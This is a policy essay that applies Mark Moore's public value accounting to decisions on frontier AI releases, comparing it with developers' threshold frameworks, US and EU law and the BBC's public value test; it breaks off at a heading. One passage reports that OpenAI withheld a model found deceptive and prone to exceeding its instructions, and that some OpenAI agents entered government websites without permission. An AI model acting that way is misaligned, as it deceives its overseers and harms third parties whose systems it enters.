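# Public Value Accounting as a Method for Deciding on Frontier AI Releases

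## What is a public value account, and how does it differ from a yes-or-no interest test?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Once a model has been trained and tested, its developer usually decides who may use it and on what terms, though a government sometimes has a say. Public value accounting is one method for making such a decision. Mark Moore, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, developed it for public agencies, whose managers spend tax money and exercise legal powers and therefore have to show citizens what they got in return. An assessor lists the costs of an action on one side of a statement and the results that the public values on the other. Under many legal rules about the public interest, an official instead answers one question, such as whether a licence would serve the public interest, and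 the proposal passes or fails.

The decision about a finished model has more than two possible outcomes. In a general release, anyone who accepts the developer's terms can use the model, usually through a website or a programming interface, while the model itself stays on computers the developer controls. A restricted release gives access only to selected users, either before general access or instead of it. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), so anyone can copy, run and modify the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of open-weight release, with the degree of openness depending on demonstrated safety and the risks in the particular context.

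A developer can also delay release, to test further or to let others prepare, or decide not to release the model. Delay and restricted release often go together. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a US executive order of June 2026 that called for both. The order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design an arrangement in which developers would give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release.

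### Moore's theory of public value

Moore introduced the idea in a 1995 book, *Creating Public Value*, when reformers were urging government managers to copy private firms by treating citizens as customers and measuring performance in numbers. Moore (2014), in *Public Value Accounting*, recalls that the idea started as an analogy with business. A company's managers use shareholders' assets to create value for shareholders. A public agency's managers hold assets that belong to everyone, so their job is to create value for citizens.

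The analogy is hard to apply when someone has to measure the value. A firm can count its revenue, which is fair evidence of what customers thought the product was worth, since they spent their own money. A police force or a clean-air regulator has no comparable figure. Economists usually use cost–benefit analysis instead, in which an analyst estimates what each person would pay to get a policy's benefits or avoid its costs, and adds up the estimates. Moore thinks these individual valuations are the wrong standard. People also hold views about how others should fare, what they owe one another and what kind of society they want to live in, and they form and revise those views by arguing with each other. Moore argues that when a government uses assets that citizens own collectively, it should judge value by the purposes citizens have settled on together, through elections, legislatures, hearings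 and consultation.

Moore admits that these processes are "quite imperfect" and treats some of their results as more binding than others. A statement of public value is less binding if officials failed to consult the people affected, explored too few solutions or left too little time for discussion. It can also go out of date as the public changes its mind about what matters most, and an account has to allow for such changes.

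What sort of thing counts as public value? Moore, Moore and colleagues (2020), in *Creating Public Value*, a teaching note that shares its title with the 1995 book, sort the possibilities into a matrix of four cells. One division runs between welfare and justice, the other between the individual and the collective. Applied to an AI model, the cells might hold the following:

| | Individual | Collective |
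|---|---|---|
| **Welfare** | Needs, wants and personal security. A student gets cheap tutoring from the model. | A prosperous economy and safe surroundings. Hospitals stay open because engineers used the model to fix flaws in their software. |
| **Justice** | Rights, dignity, autonomy and the fair imposition of duties. A fraudster uses the model to imitate someone's voice. | Equal protection and fair treatment of groups. Large firms get months of access before small ones. |

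Most of what a business normally counts as value falls in the upper left cell. Moore and colleagues caution that a manager has to start with the actual problem and find out from the people concerned what they need and what rights they have. Only then can the manager use the cells to check for omissions, since the matrix does not generate a list of the values at stake in a given case. They also separate outputs from outcomes. A school's outputs include lessons, tests and free meals, while the outcome is adults who can learn, work and take part in civic life. A model's number of users is likewise an output, so a developer who reports only that number has not yet shown any public value.

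In what Moore calls the strategic triangle, a sound proposal needs three things: value, legitimacy and support, and operational capacity. Legitimacy and support come from the authorising environment, the people and bodies whose consent or backing an action needs. The Bloomberg Harvard City Leadership Initiative's *Public Value Tool Kit Graphics* (2020) show the public manager surrounded by legislators, courts, the chief elected executive, interest groups, the media, the agency's own employees and ordinary citizens. Operational capacity is the staff, tools, time and powers needed to carry out the action and manage its effects.

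A manager has to satisfy all three conditions at once, and they have to fit each other. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Understanding Public Value* (2017), a record of a seminar Moore gave to senior New Zealand officials, describes an agency with plenty of support but no means of acting on it as "big hat and no cattle". A government with a clear mandate to inspect frontier models but no staff able to do so would be in that position.

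*Public Design Evidence Review* (Kattel and Gronchi, 2025), a literature review for the British government, reports two objections to the theory from the political scientists Rod Rhodes and John Wanna. They charged Moore with inviting civil servants to usurp the will of elected governments and with setting them the "impossible" task of defining public value in advance. Moore's defenders reply that political decisions still bind the manager, and that the content of public value depends on the circumstances. But if assessors have to work out that content case by case, two competent assessors can fill in the same form differently.

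Barry Bozeman, another scholar of public administration, developed a rival theory, which *The Political Economy of Public Values* calls "quite different" from Moore's. Moore starts with a manager's task and asks what the manager can achieve, whereas Bozeman starts with the values a society already shares and looks for cases where neither markets nor government provide what those values require. He calls these cases public value failure.

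### The account, line by line

Moore, in *Recognizing Public Value* (2013), turned the theory into a form of bookkeeping. The general layout, which Kattel and Gronchi reproduce, has these lines:

| Negative public value | Positive public value |
|---|---|
| Financial costs | Achievement of the collectively defined mission, or desired social outcomes |
| Unintended negative consequences | Unintended positive consequences |
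| Social cost of using state authority | Client satisfaction, among those who receive a service and those who bear an obligation |
| | Justice and fairness, in individual dealings and in overall results |

The first case in *Recognizing Public Value* is the New York City Police Department under William Bratton, who became commissioner in 1994. The department had compiled crime statistics only once a quarter. Jack Maple, one of Bratton's deputies, demanded weekly figures and had them by the end of February. In late March, Bratton announced a goal of cutting crime by 10 percent that year. A department managed by a single number has something close to a company's bottom line, and the case helps show what such a number leaves out.

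An assessor drawing up an account for that year would begin with money, including the income-tax surcharge New Yorkers were paying to hire about six thousand more officers. Moore considers financial costs the easiest line to fill in, since governments buy labour and equipment at market prices, but adds in a note that governments record operating expenses much better than future risks and liabilities. That gap is minor for a police force but would be larger for a technology whose main costs may arise after the decision.

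The line for state authority is Moore's most distinctive addition. Bratton's officers cracked down on public drinking, aggressive begging and other petty offences, and their superiors told them to treat every arrest as a chance to get a gun off the streets. Each stop or arrest takes away some of a person's freedom. Moore records this as a loss even where the police act lawfully and for good reason, and compares it to a government ordering polluters to stop instead of paying them to stop. The air ends up equally clean either way. If the accountant records only money, the order looks almost free and the payment looks expensive, although the order also uses up something that citizens value. Moore concedes that nobody can measure authority well or put a price on it. An assessor can still often tell whether one policy uses more of it than another, and courts make similar judgments when they review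 officials' actions.

On the positive side of the account, the fall in crime goes under the mission, because voters and their representatives had asked for it. Client satisfaction covers people who deal with the agency directly, and Moore includes those on whom it imposes duties (the "obligatees") as well as those it serves. Here that means people under arrest as well as people who call for help. Moore does not expect obligatees to be happy, and neither group's satisfaction settles the matter, because the final judges are citizens as a whole. Justice and fairness apply both to individual dealings, such as whether an officer respected the rights of the person being searched, and to overall results, such as whether some neighbourhoods bore most of the searches. The two lines for unintended consequences cover the policy's effects outside its purpose, good or bad.

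These lines draw on two traditions in ethics. Utilitarians judge an action by its effects on people's welfare, while deontologists ask whether it respects rights and duties. Moore applies both standards to the use of money and the use of authority. Citizens want officials to spend taxes efficiently and fairly, and to use coercive powers sparingly and justly.

The account does not produce a single net figure. Moore says that an action creates net value when its results are worth more than its costs, but gives no rate for weighing a 10 percent fall in crime against a given number of unjustified searches. Kattel and Gronchi accordingly class the account as a heuristic, an aid to exploring a problem, rather than a formal method of evaluation. A decision-maker still has to look at both columns and make a judgment. The account also covers only the first corner of the triangle. Moore later put it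 inside a larger "scorecard" with further lists for legitimacy and capacity, which a decision-maker also needs to state the conditions under which an action would be worth taking.

Few governments have tried public value accounting. The most ambitious attempt that Kattel and Gronchi describe was in South Australia between 2015 and 2018, when the state government called for a public value account with each cabinet proposal. They explain the reform's procedures but give no evidence on whether the cabinet's decisions improved.

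### Yes-or-no interest tests

In a yes-or-no interest test, the decision-maker determines only whether an action is in the public interest, or whether its risk is below a set level. For example, under the US Communications Act of 1934, the Federal Communications Commission grants a broadcasting licence if it finds that doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Similarly, under the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public authority may refuse a request for many kinds of sensitive information only if the public interest in withholding the information outweighs the public interest in disclosing it.

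Officials applying these tests weigh competing considerations. The British rule expressly requires them to, and an authority that refuses a request has to give its reasons. The Commission often writes long explanations and attaches conditions to licences. Both methods therefore involve judgment and end in a decision, but they differ in what the decision-maker has to write down. A yes-or-no test requires a finding on one question. To complete an account and the triangle around it, an official has to record what went into the weighing, who gains and who loses, and what has to be true for the result to hold.

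Suppose a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and a regulator must decide whether to approve its release. Under a yes-or-no test, the regulator might conclude that release is in the public interest. Under public value accounting, the regulator would draw up one account for general release and another for restricting access to the maintainers of widely used software for, say, three months. The first account would show benefits reaching every user at once and losses falling on organisations that are slow to repair their systems. In the second, those losses would shrink, but some users would lose three months of benefit, and firms outside the chosen group could object on grounds of fairness. The second account would also depend on the maintainers repairing the worst flaws within three months. If they were far behind schedule by the second month, anyone with the record could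 see which assumption had failed and ask for the decision to be reopened. With only a "yes" on record, it would be much harder to tell whether the regulator had overestimated the maintainers or never considered them.

An account takes longer to write than a yes-or-no finding, and someone who wants a particular answer can list more benefits or harms to support it. A developer filling in its own account would have a strong incentive to overstate the benefits, most of which are hard to check beforehand. A fixed risk level is cruder, but it is harder to evade by argument, and a company can know in advance what it has to meet.

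### From public services to AI models

Moore and Bozeman designed their frameworks for public services and public policy, not for AI releases. A search found no published public value account of a frontier release, so applying the frameworks to one requires combining the literature on public administration with the literature on releasing AI models.

Several lines change meaning when the account covers a model release instead of a police department. A developer spends private money, so the financial line would include only public money, such as what a government pays for testing or for repairs after an attack. The mission line is harder to fill in because no legislature has given a commercial model a mission. New Yorkers had elected a mayor who promised less crime, but an assessor of a model would have to take the desired outcomes from existing law and policy or argue for them openly. The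 state authority line is empty when a company releases a model voluntarily, but it has a negative entry when a government orders a delay or a refusal, even a well-founded one. Unintended harm could outweigh all the other lines, which it does not typically do for a police department, because it would have to include everything that strangers might do with the model.

Deciding who counts as the public also becomes harder. Moore acknowledges that the word "citizen" leaves some affected people without standing, and a model reaches people in other countries more easily than a police patrol does. Moore also argues that the public should be the judge because an agency uses public money and authority. A company releasing its own product may use neither, so the objection that AI companies are not public managers has some force.

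*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) is the closest thing to a public value account that the search found. It treats release as a game involving an AI laboratory, a defender and an adversary. It compares a public release, in which both sides get the newest model, with a "pre-release", in which the defender gets it first and the adversary stays one generation behind. The comparison covers five models, from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with 150 runs for each step from one model to the next to allow for uncertainty in the inputs. Pre-release was the laboratory's best choice in 80 to 95 percent of runs. The share was highest for the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which was the largest jump in offensive ability. The defender's median head start for that step was 12 rounds of the game.

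These results matter for choosing how to release a model, because the same model does more or less good depending on who gets it first. A single verdict on whether to release it would miss that difference. *The Oracle's Gambit* reports gains in the defender's welfare and in attacks averted, both of which belong in the upper half of Moore's matrix. An assessor could copy these gains into an account almost unchanged, but would need other evidence to fill in the lines on fairness and authority, starting with which defenders get the head start and who chose them.

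## How do developers and lawmakers decide on frontier releases now?

Most large developers use a threshold method to decide on releases. The developer names a capability that could lead to very serious harm, tests each new model for it, and adds safeguards if the model has it. Once the developer judges the safeguards good enough, it can release the model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published frameworks of this kind by February 2025. Anthropic used one too until February 2026, when it adopted a policy that also requires it to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Lawmakers in New York, California and the European Union have mostly built their rules around the developers' own frameworks and left each release decision to the companies.

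### How a threshold works

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could cause such harm, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the "Critical" threshold if it could open up new ones. The scheme was still in use in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the tests and safeguards for a new model, covers the same three areas and the evaluations for High and Critical before the safeguards.

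Testers have to find out which side of the line a model falls on. They cannot let anyone build a weapon, so they use stand-ins, such as expert questions about laboratory work or practice networks for the model to break into. They also have to draw out the model's full ability, because an attacker may spend months doing so. In a log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests in 2024 lacked basic techniques for this, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. The company thought it unlikely that this had led it to badly underestimate its models.

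Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science background make and use a chemical or biological weapon of catastrophic potential. For these models, Anthropic runs separate AI filters on what users ask and what the model answers, vets users who need an exemption, pays outsiders to look for ways around the filters, and guards the model's weights against theft.

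At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are enough, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. A model can therefore cross a threshold and still go on sale. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 even though its hacking ability met the company's Critical threshold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). A limited group of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days.

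Google DeepMind works in much the same way. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking, AI research and the manipulation of people. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before launch. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 started from outcomes instead of abilities. It described possible catastrophes involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and Meta then assessed how much a model would help someone cause one. If the model would uniquely enable the catastrophe, Meta would stop developing it. If the model would help significantly but not uniquely enable the catastrophe, Meta would hold back release until it had reduced the risk.

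All three companies believe that AI has large benefits, but they give those benefits different roles in the decision. OpenAI treats them as the reason to have safeguards at all, but bases its decision on whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote about weighing overall benefits against risks when it introduced its framework in 2024, but its launch reviews concern the capability levels and the safety case. Meta went furthest, saying it intended to consider benefits alongside risks when deciding how to develop and release a model. None of the three explained how staff should measure a benefit or how large it must be to change a decision.

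### What the law requires

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways, such as with a biological weapon.

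The word "unreasonable" would probably have brought benefits into this test. American courts use the same idea in negligence cases. Judge Learned Hand expressed it as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under his formula, someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. If the precaution is to delay an AI model, *B* includes whatever the public would have gained from the model during the delay. Suppose a three-month delay would cost users $50 million in benefits and remove a 1 percent chance of $2 billion in damage. Then *P* × *L* is $20 million, and releasing the model at once would not be negligent. If the chance of damage were 5 percent, *P* × *L* would be $100 million, and the developer ought to wait. A New York court might have interpreted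 the word differently, but it would have struggled to call a risk unreasonable without considering what people stood to gain by taking it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments removed the ban before it took effect. From 1 January 2027, the law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

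In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had already vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a similar ban on unreasonable risk. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires disclosure. It applies in full to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they use their assessments in deciding whether to deploy a model. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of those assessments. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, which includes breaking its own framework. Developers still choose their own thresholds, so it would be hard to fault one that follows a lax framework.

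Of the three sets of rules, only the European ones require a developer to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. A company that signs the code has to define tiers of risk in advance, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and state which tiers it would accept. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or recall a model, a power that neither American law gives to a state.

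One part of the European code resembles the record a public value account would produce. The developer must give the regulator a detailed justification for accepting the risks and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A regulator could use this statement to reopen a decision, much as it could use a missed deadline for software repairs. But the justification covers only risk, and neither the code nor the two state laws require a developer to explain what a release would do for the public or who would go without if the developer cancelled it.

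### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. OpenAI confirmed the same day that it was holding the model back. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

The problem was the model's behaviour. It had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, according to Jain's statements in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that it tended not to check back for further directions. Jain also said that the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks,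 and that OpenAI had to balance this improvement against unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The previous week, OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and, among other things, entered government websites without permission.

OpenAI's framework sets High and Critical thresholds in three areas, and none of these findings belongs to them. GPT-6 Astra had crossed a Critical threshold in one of those areas, and OpenAI sold it with restrictions. OpenAI withheld its successor because of deception and overreach. Weeks earlier, the company had presented GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, so it was clearly testing for this. But in the remarks quoted by the press, Jain did not explain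 how OpenAI had set the required standard, what score would have met it, or by how much the model missed it, so an outsider could not use those remarks to predict whether the next model would pass.

Journalists disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, described a delay, as did Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026). The headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* suggests a delay, but the summary describes a choice not to release. Ray wrote that OpenAI "would not release" the model. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cited the New York Times for the word "scrapped", and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, attributed the report of a cancellation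 to the Wall Street Journal.

In a public value account, the size of the loss depends on whether OpenAI delayed the model or cancelled it. Users lost some weeks of use if OpenAI delayed it, but if OpenAI cancelled it, they lost whatever it could do that no other product on the market could, until something as good came along. The GPT-6.2 system card appeared on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned release, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned. If GPT-6.2 Astra could do everything its cancelled predecessor could, the loss to users was probably modest.

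There appears to be no public estimate of that loss. Gangwar reports that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help. An assessor would want to know which tasks, who would have used the model for them, and how much better it was than the version already on sale. The assessor would then weigh that benefit against the harm to people whose systems the model might have entered without permission. Many of them would not have been OpenAI's customers and would have gained little from the model's persistence.

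OpenAI may well have made the right decision. Jackson thinks it did, but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. A model that deceives its users and oversteps its instructions is also less useful to them, so benefits and safety may have favored the same decision. The missing estimate would matter more for a model that was very useful and only slightly worse behaved than the last one. Saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" would be a poor explanation for withholding it from someone who needed it for medical research.

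### Anthropic's change of method

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and the policy followed the threshold method until early 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic made four smaller revisions by July, and version 3.4 was still current when the company last updated the policy's web page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

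Anthropic explains the change as a response to competition. Its old promise applied regardless of what other developers did. The company argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It concedes that this has not happened yet. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

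Instead of following the old rule, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Much of the report covers thresholds and safeguards, as before, but it must now also include a "risk-benefit determination" explaining whether the benefits justify the risks the company has identified, and why. The policy covers this determination in one sentence and does not list benefits to consider, set a standard of evidence or require the company to identify who gains.

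Anthropic has to write a separate, fuller section on benefits only if it finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk and defends its own conduct partly by arguing that its models add little to that risk. The section covers the benefits of keeping Anthropic's existing models or advancing the frontier, including the company's ability to contribute to safety research and policy. Anthropic also has to describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

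The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve the result. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company will do next, then send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in Anthropic that helps to choose its directors. If the argument about adding little risk plays a major role, the board and the trust must both give explicit approval. Outside experts have to review the report only if it covers models that can automate AI research and leaves out information that matters, or if the trust asks for a review. The policy directs them to comment on the quality of the risk analysis and on what the company has withheld, but not to check the claims about benefits.

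The timing of the reports limits their use in release decisions. They come out on a schedule and cover all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones together. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not call for an analysis of the model's benefits. Anthropic could therefore release a model, explain its risks the same day, and not address whether the release was worth the risks until a general statement months later.

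*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, is cautiously favourable. GovAI welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency, but notes that they still depend largely on the company's own reporting. It prefers a developer that is honest about its constraints to one that leaves in place a promise it will not follow in practice, but fears that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

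### Anthropic's reports beside Moore's account

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was the first under the new policy. It states Anthropic's belief, in terms familiar from Moore, that the company's work to date would "pass a societal cost-benefit test". The report gives a good deal of evidence on the risk side of that test. For each of four dangers, it describes how the danger might come about and sets out the company's tests and safeguards. It rates the danger from AI-automated research as very low, and the dangers of sabotage by Anthropic's own models and of known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rates the danger from new types of these weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic had announced that these reports would "quantify risk", but the summary gives the ratings in words rather than numbers.

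The benefits side is much shorter. The chapter on sabotage takes up 45 pages and the section on benefits about four, and the risk-benefit determination itself fits on one. Set against the lines of Moore's account, the report's contents look like this:

| Line in Moore's account | Contents of the February report |
|---|---|
| Unintended negative consequences | Four catastrophic risks, with evidence and a rating in words for each |
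| Desired social outcomes | "Especially beneficial" uses of AI, safer practices, informing the world about AI |
| Client satisfaction | No section |
| Justice and fairness | No section |
| Financial costs to the public | No section |

Anthropic deliberately limits the reports to catastrophic risks and deals with other harms through its rules for users and separate research. A public value account would have to include those other harms, because fraud or loss of privacy may be far more likely than a catastrophe and may affect people who don't benefit from the model.

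The kind of benefit claimed is more of a problem. In the summary, Anthropic argues that continuing to develop and release its models keeps the company "in position to carry out a number of potentially beneficial activities", not that the models have made people healthier or better off. In Moore's terms, this is closer to operational capacity than to public value, because it gives Anthropic the means to do good later. A hospital would be making a similar argument if it justified a risky treatment by pointing to the research it could fund with the fees. Anthropic's argument may be correct if the company does make the industry safer, but it would support almost any release that helps the company stay at the frontier. It also doesn't help anyone choose between a general release and a restricted one if the company could survive either.

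No section in this structure covers users as a group, people who never use the model but could suffer from it, or how gains and risks differ between countries or income groups. Anthropic also judges its success against its own mission, not one that citizens have set.

In February, Anthropic had already concluded that each risk was low, so even a modest benefit would outweigh them. The test will be harder to pass once the company rates a risk as high, which is also when the extra analysis of benefits may become compulsory. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August takes the analysis of harm much further. It recasts the chapter on misaligned models as eight numbered claims, including that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the assessment. Under Moore's account, claims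 about benefits need comparable care.

At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which opens with the good that AI could do in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty. He argues that the size of the risks depends on how developers build AI, so whether to build it cannot be the only question. A pause delays some of those benefits. The policy does not specifically require the company to estimate how much the public loses when it holds a model back, and nothing required OpenAI to make such an estimate in September.

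### The case for thresholds, and what they leave unsaid

Thresholds have advantages over a balancing exercise. A developer knows before training a model what it will have to show, so it can start work on the safeguards early. Outsiders can also check whether the developer complied. In 2024, Anthropic found and disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late under its policy, which required tests at least every three months. A breach of a "benefits justify the risks" standard could not be identified that precisely.

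A rule that ignores benefits is also harder to weaken by argument. Shortly before a launch, the people who want to go ahead can usually point to sales forecasts and waiting customers, while those who want to stop can point only to a harm that may never happen. If benefits count, each new customer becomes a reason to accept a little more risk. Under a fixed threshold, the safety team can answer that customer demand is irrelevant. This is probably the best reason to be wary of replacing thresholds with an account that the developer fills in itself.

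Even so, a developer can move a threshold or change the safeguards that go with it. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic wrote in the policy's change log that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that few employees were in a position to steal a model. This reasoning may be sound, but judging it requires weighing the risk against the cost of stronger protection, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

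People who set thresholds make value judgements and usually don't write them down. Definitions of disaster, for example, vary widely. An accident that killed 60 people could count as catastrophic under California's law, which sets the line at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but it would have fallen short of the 100 in New York's first bill and far short of the thousands in OpenAI's framework. Each definition also treats a dollar amount of damage as equally serious. That amount is $1 billion in both California's law and New York's bill, which is about $20 million per casualty in California and $10 million in New York. If OpenAI's "thousands" means 2,000 people and its "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, its figure is $100 million per casualty. These numbers help determine which dangers a developer will test for, and the documents give no reasons for them, though probably nobody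 meant them as prices on human lives.

Some thresholds are also too vague to apply without judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic has since redefined the threshold, and the July version can be crossed in two ways. Either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the overall pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is automating the research. If AI only keeps up a pace that would otherwise have fallen, that does not count as a doubling, even if AI is speeding up the research dramatically. Anthropic argues that a steady pace gives less reason to expect a runaway acceleration. Someone more worried about humans losing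 track of the research would draw the line elsewhere, and their disagreement with Anthropic would be about values as well as evidence.

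## Has a public value test ever decided whether something new could be launched?

For ten years from 2007, the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, could not launch a major new service without a public value test. Households that watch television fund the BBC through a compulsory annual licence fee. Officials compared what a proposed service would do for the public with the damage it might do to commercial competitors. They approved the iPlayer, the BBC's online catch-up service, in 2007 and refused a local video news service in 2009. Norway has applied a related idea to genetically modified organisms since 1993.

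### How the BBC's test worked

*The BBC and "public value"* (Collins, 2007) traces the idea behind the public value test from Moore's 1995 book, through a 2002 British Cabinet Office paper, to the BBC, which used it to argue for the renewal of its Royal Charter. Competitors were complaining that the BBC, with its guaranteed income, was crowding them out. The UK Government offered the test as part of a compromise in a 2006 White Paper. The BBC could keep up with new technology, but the public value of each new service or significant change would first be weighed against its effect on the market.

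The BBC Trust, which supervised the BBC's managers, judged how far a proposal would serve the six public purposes in the Charter, such as sustaining citizenship and promoting education. In its decisions, the Trust used much the same terms as the BBC did to rate its services: reach, quality, impact and value for money. Ofcom, the communications regulator, separately assessed the effect on commercial companies and took no view on whether licence fee payers would benefit.

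The Trust then combined the two assessments without a formula, published a provisional decision, consulted the public and made a final decision. Caroline Thomson, the BBC's director of strategy, predicted "a large element of judgement", and Collins saw little reason to doubt it.

Collins was less sure that the Trust would be independent. It had about thirty staff, worked from a BBC building and included several of the governors it had replaced. Licence fee payers could comment on a proposal but had no power over the result, so the BBC had left out the part of Moore's theory in which users share in decisions.

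### The iPlayer

The first test covered four services: catch-up television over cable, catch-up television over the internet, live channels over the internet, and radio programmes that listeners could download and keep. Ofcom expected the three video services to account for about three billion hours of viewing a year by 2011, or 3 percent of the UK total, according to informitv, a trade publication. It thought internet catch-up alone would give the BBC 26 percent of the market for internet video on demand. Ofcom also estimated that the extra broadband capacity would cost between £400 million and £830 million over five years, and left the Trust to decide how to count that cost.

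Ofcom nevertheless supported the BBC's entry because it expected the BBC to make the whole market grow. *First Market Assessment of New BBC On-Demand Proposals* (Prosser, 2007) explains that Ofcom objected to particular features. One was "series stacking", which would let viewers collect every episode of a series until a week after the last one. Critics compared this to giving away the DVD boxed set. Ofcom wanted a much narrower definition of a series, or no stacking at all if nobody could find a workable one. It also objected to letting viewers store downloaded programmes for 13 weeks, and to free downloads of classical music and book readings, which might discourage companies from investing in their own products.

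The Trust provisionally approved all four services on 31 January 2007, eight days after the date of Ofcom's report. It cut the storage period to 30 days, promised a tighter definition of a series, and excluded audiobooks and classical music from the free downloads. According to informitv's *BBC Trust recommends iPlayer following public value test* (2007), the iPlayer depended on Microsoft's copy protection, which shut out people with Apple or Linux computers, and the Trust's conditions included an expectation that the BBC would fix this within 24 months.

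About 10,500 people and organisations responded to the consultation, according to The Media Leader's *BBC Trust Gives iPlayer Final Approval*. The Trust then amended two of its conditions and set an annual quota of 15 percent for series stacking. Marketing Week's *iPlayer given the green light by BBC Trust* (2007) reports that the Trust gave final approval on 30 April, although commercial rivals still feared that the BBC would dominate the market.

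The conditions had drawbacks. Mark Thompson, the BBC's director-general, praised the test as rigorous but objected to the ban on classical music downloads, in remarks published by AIB, a broadcasters' association. The ban was meant to keep record companies and other sellers investing, but it denied classical listeners downloads that the BBC's research suggested they wanted. The Trust also amended existing service licences instead of issuing a new one, which informitv took to mean that the BBC would not have to publish the iPlayer's budget. If so, an outsider would have struggled to fill in even the financial line of Moore's account, which is usually the easiest.

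### Local video

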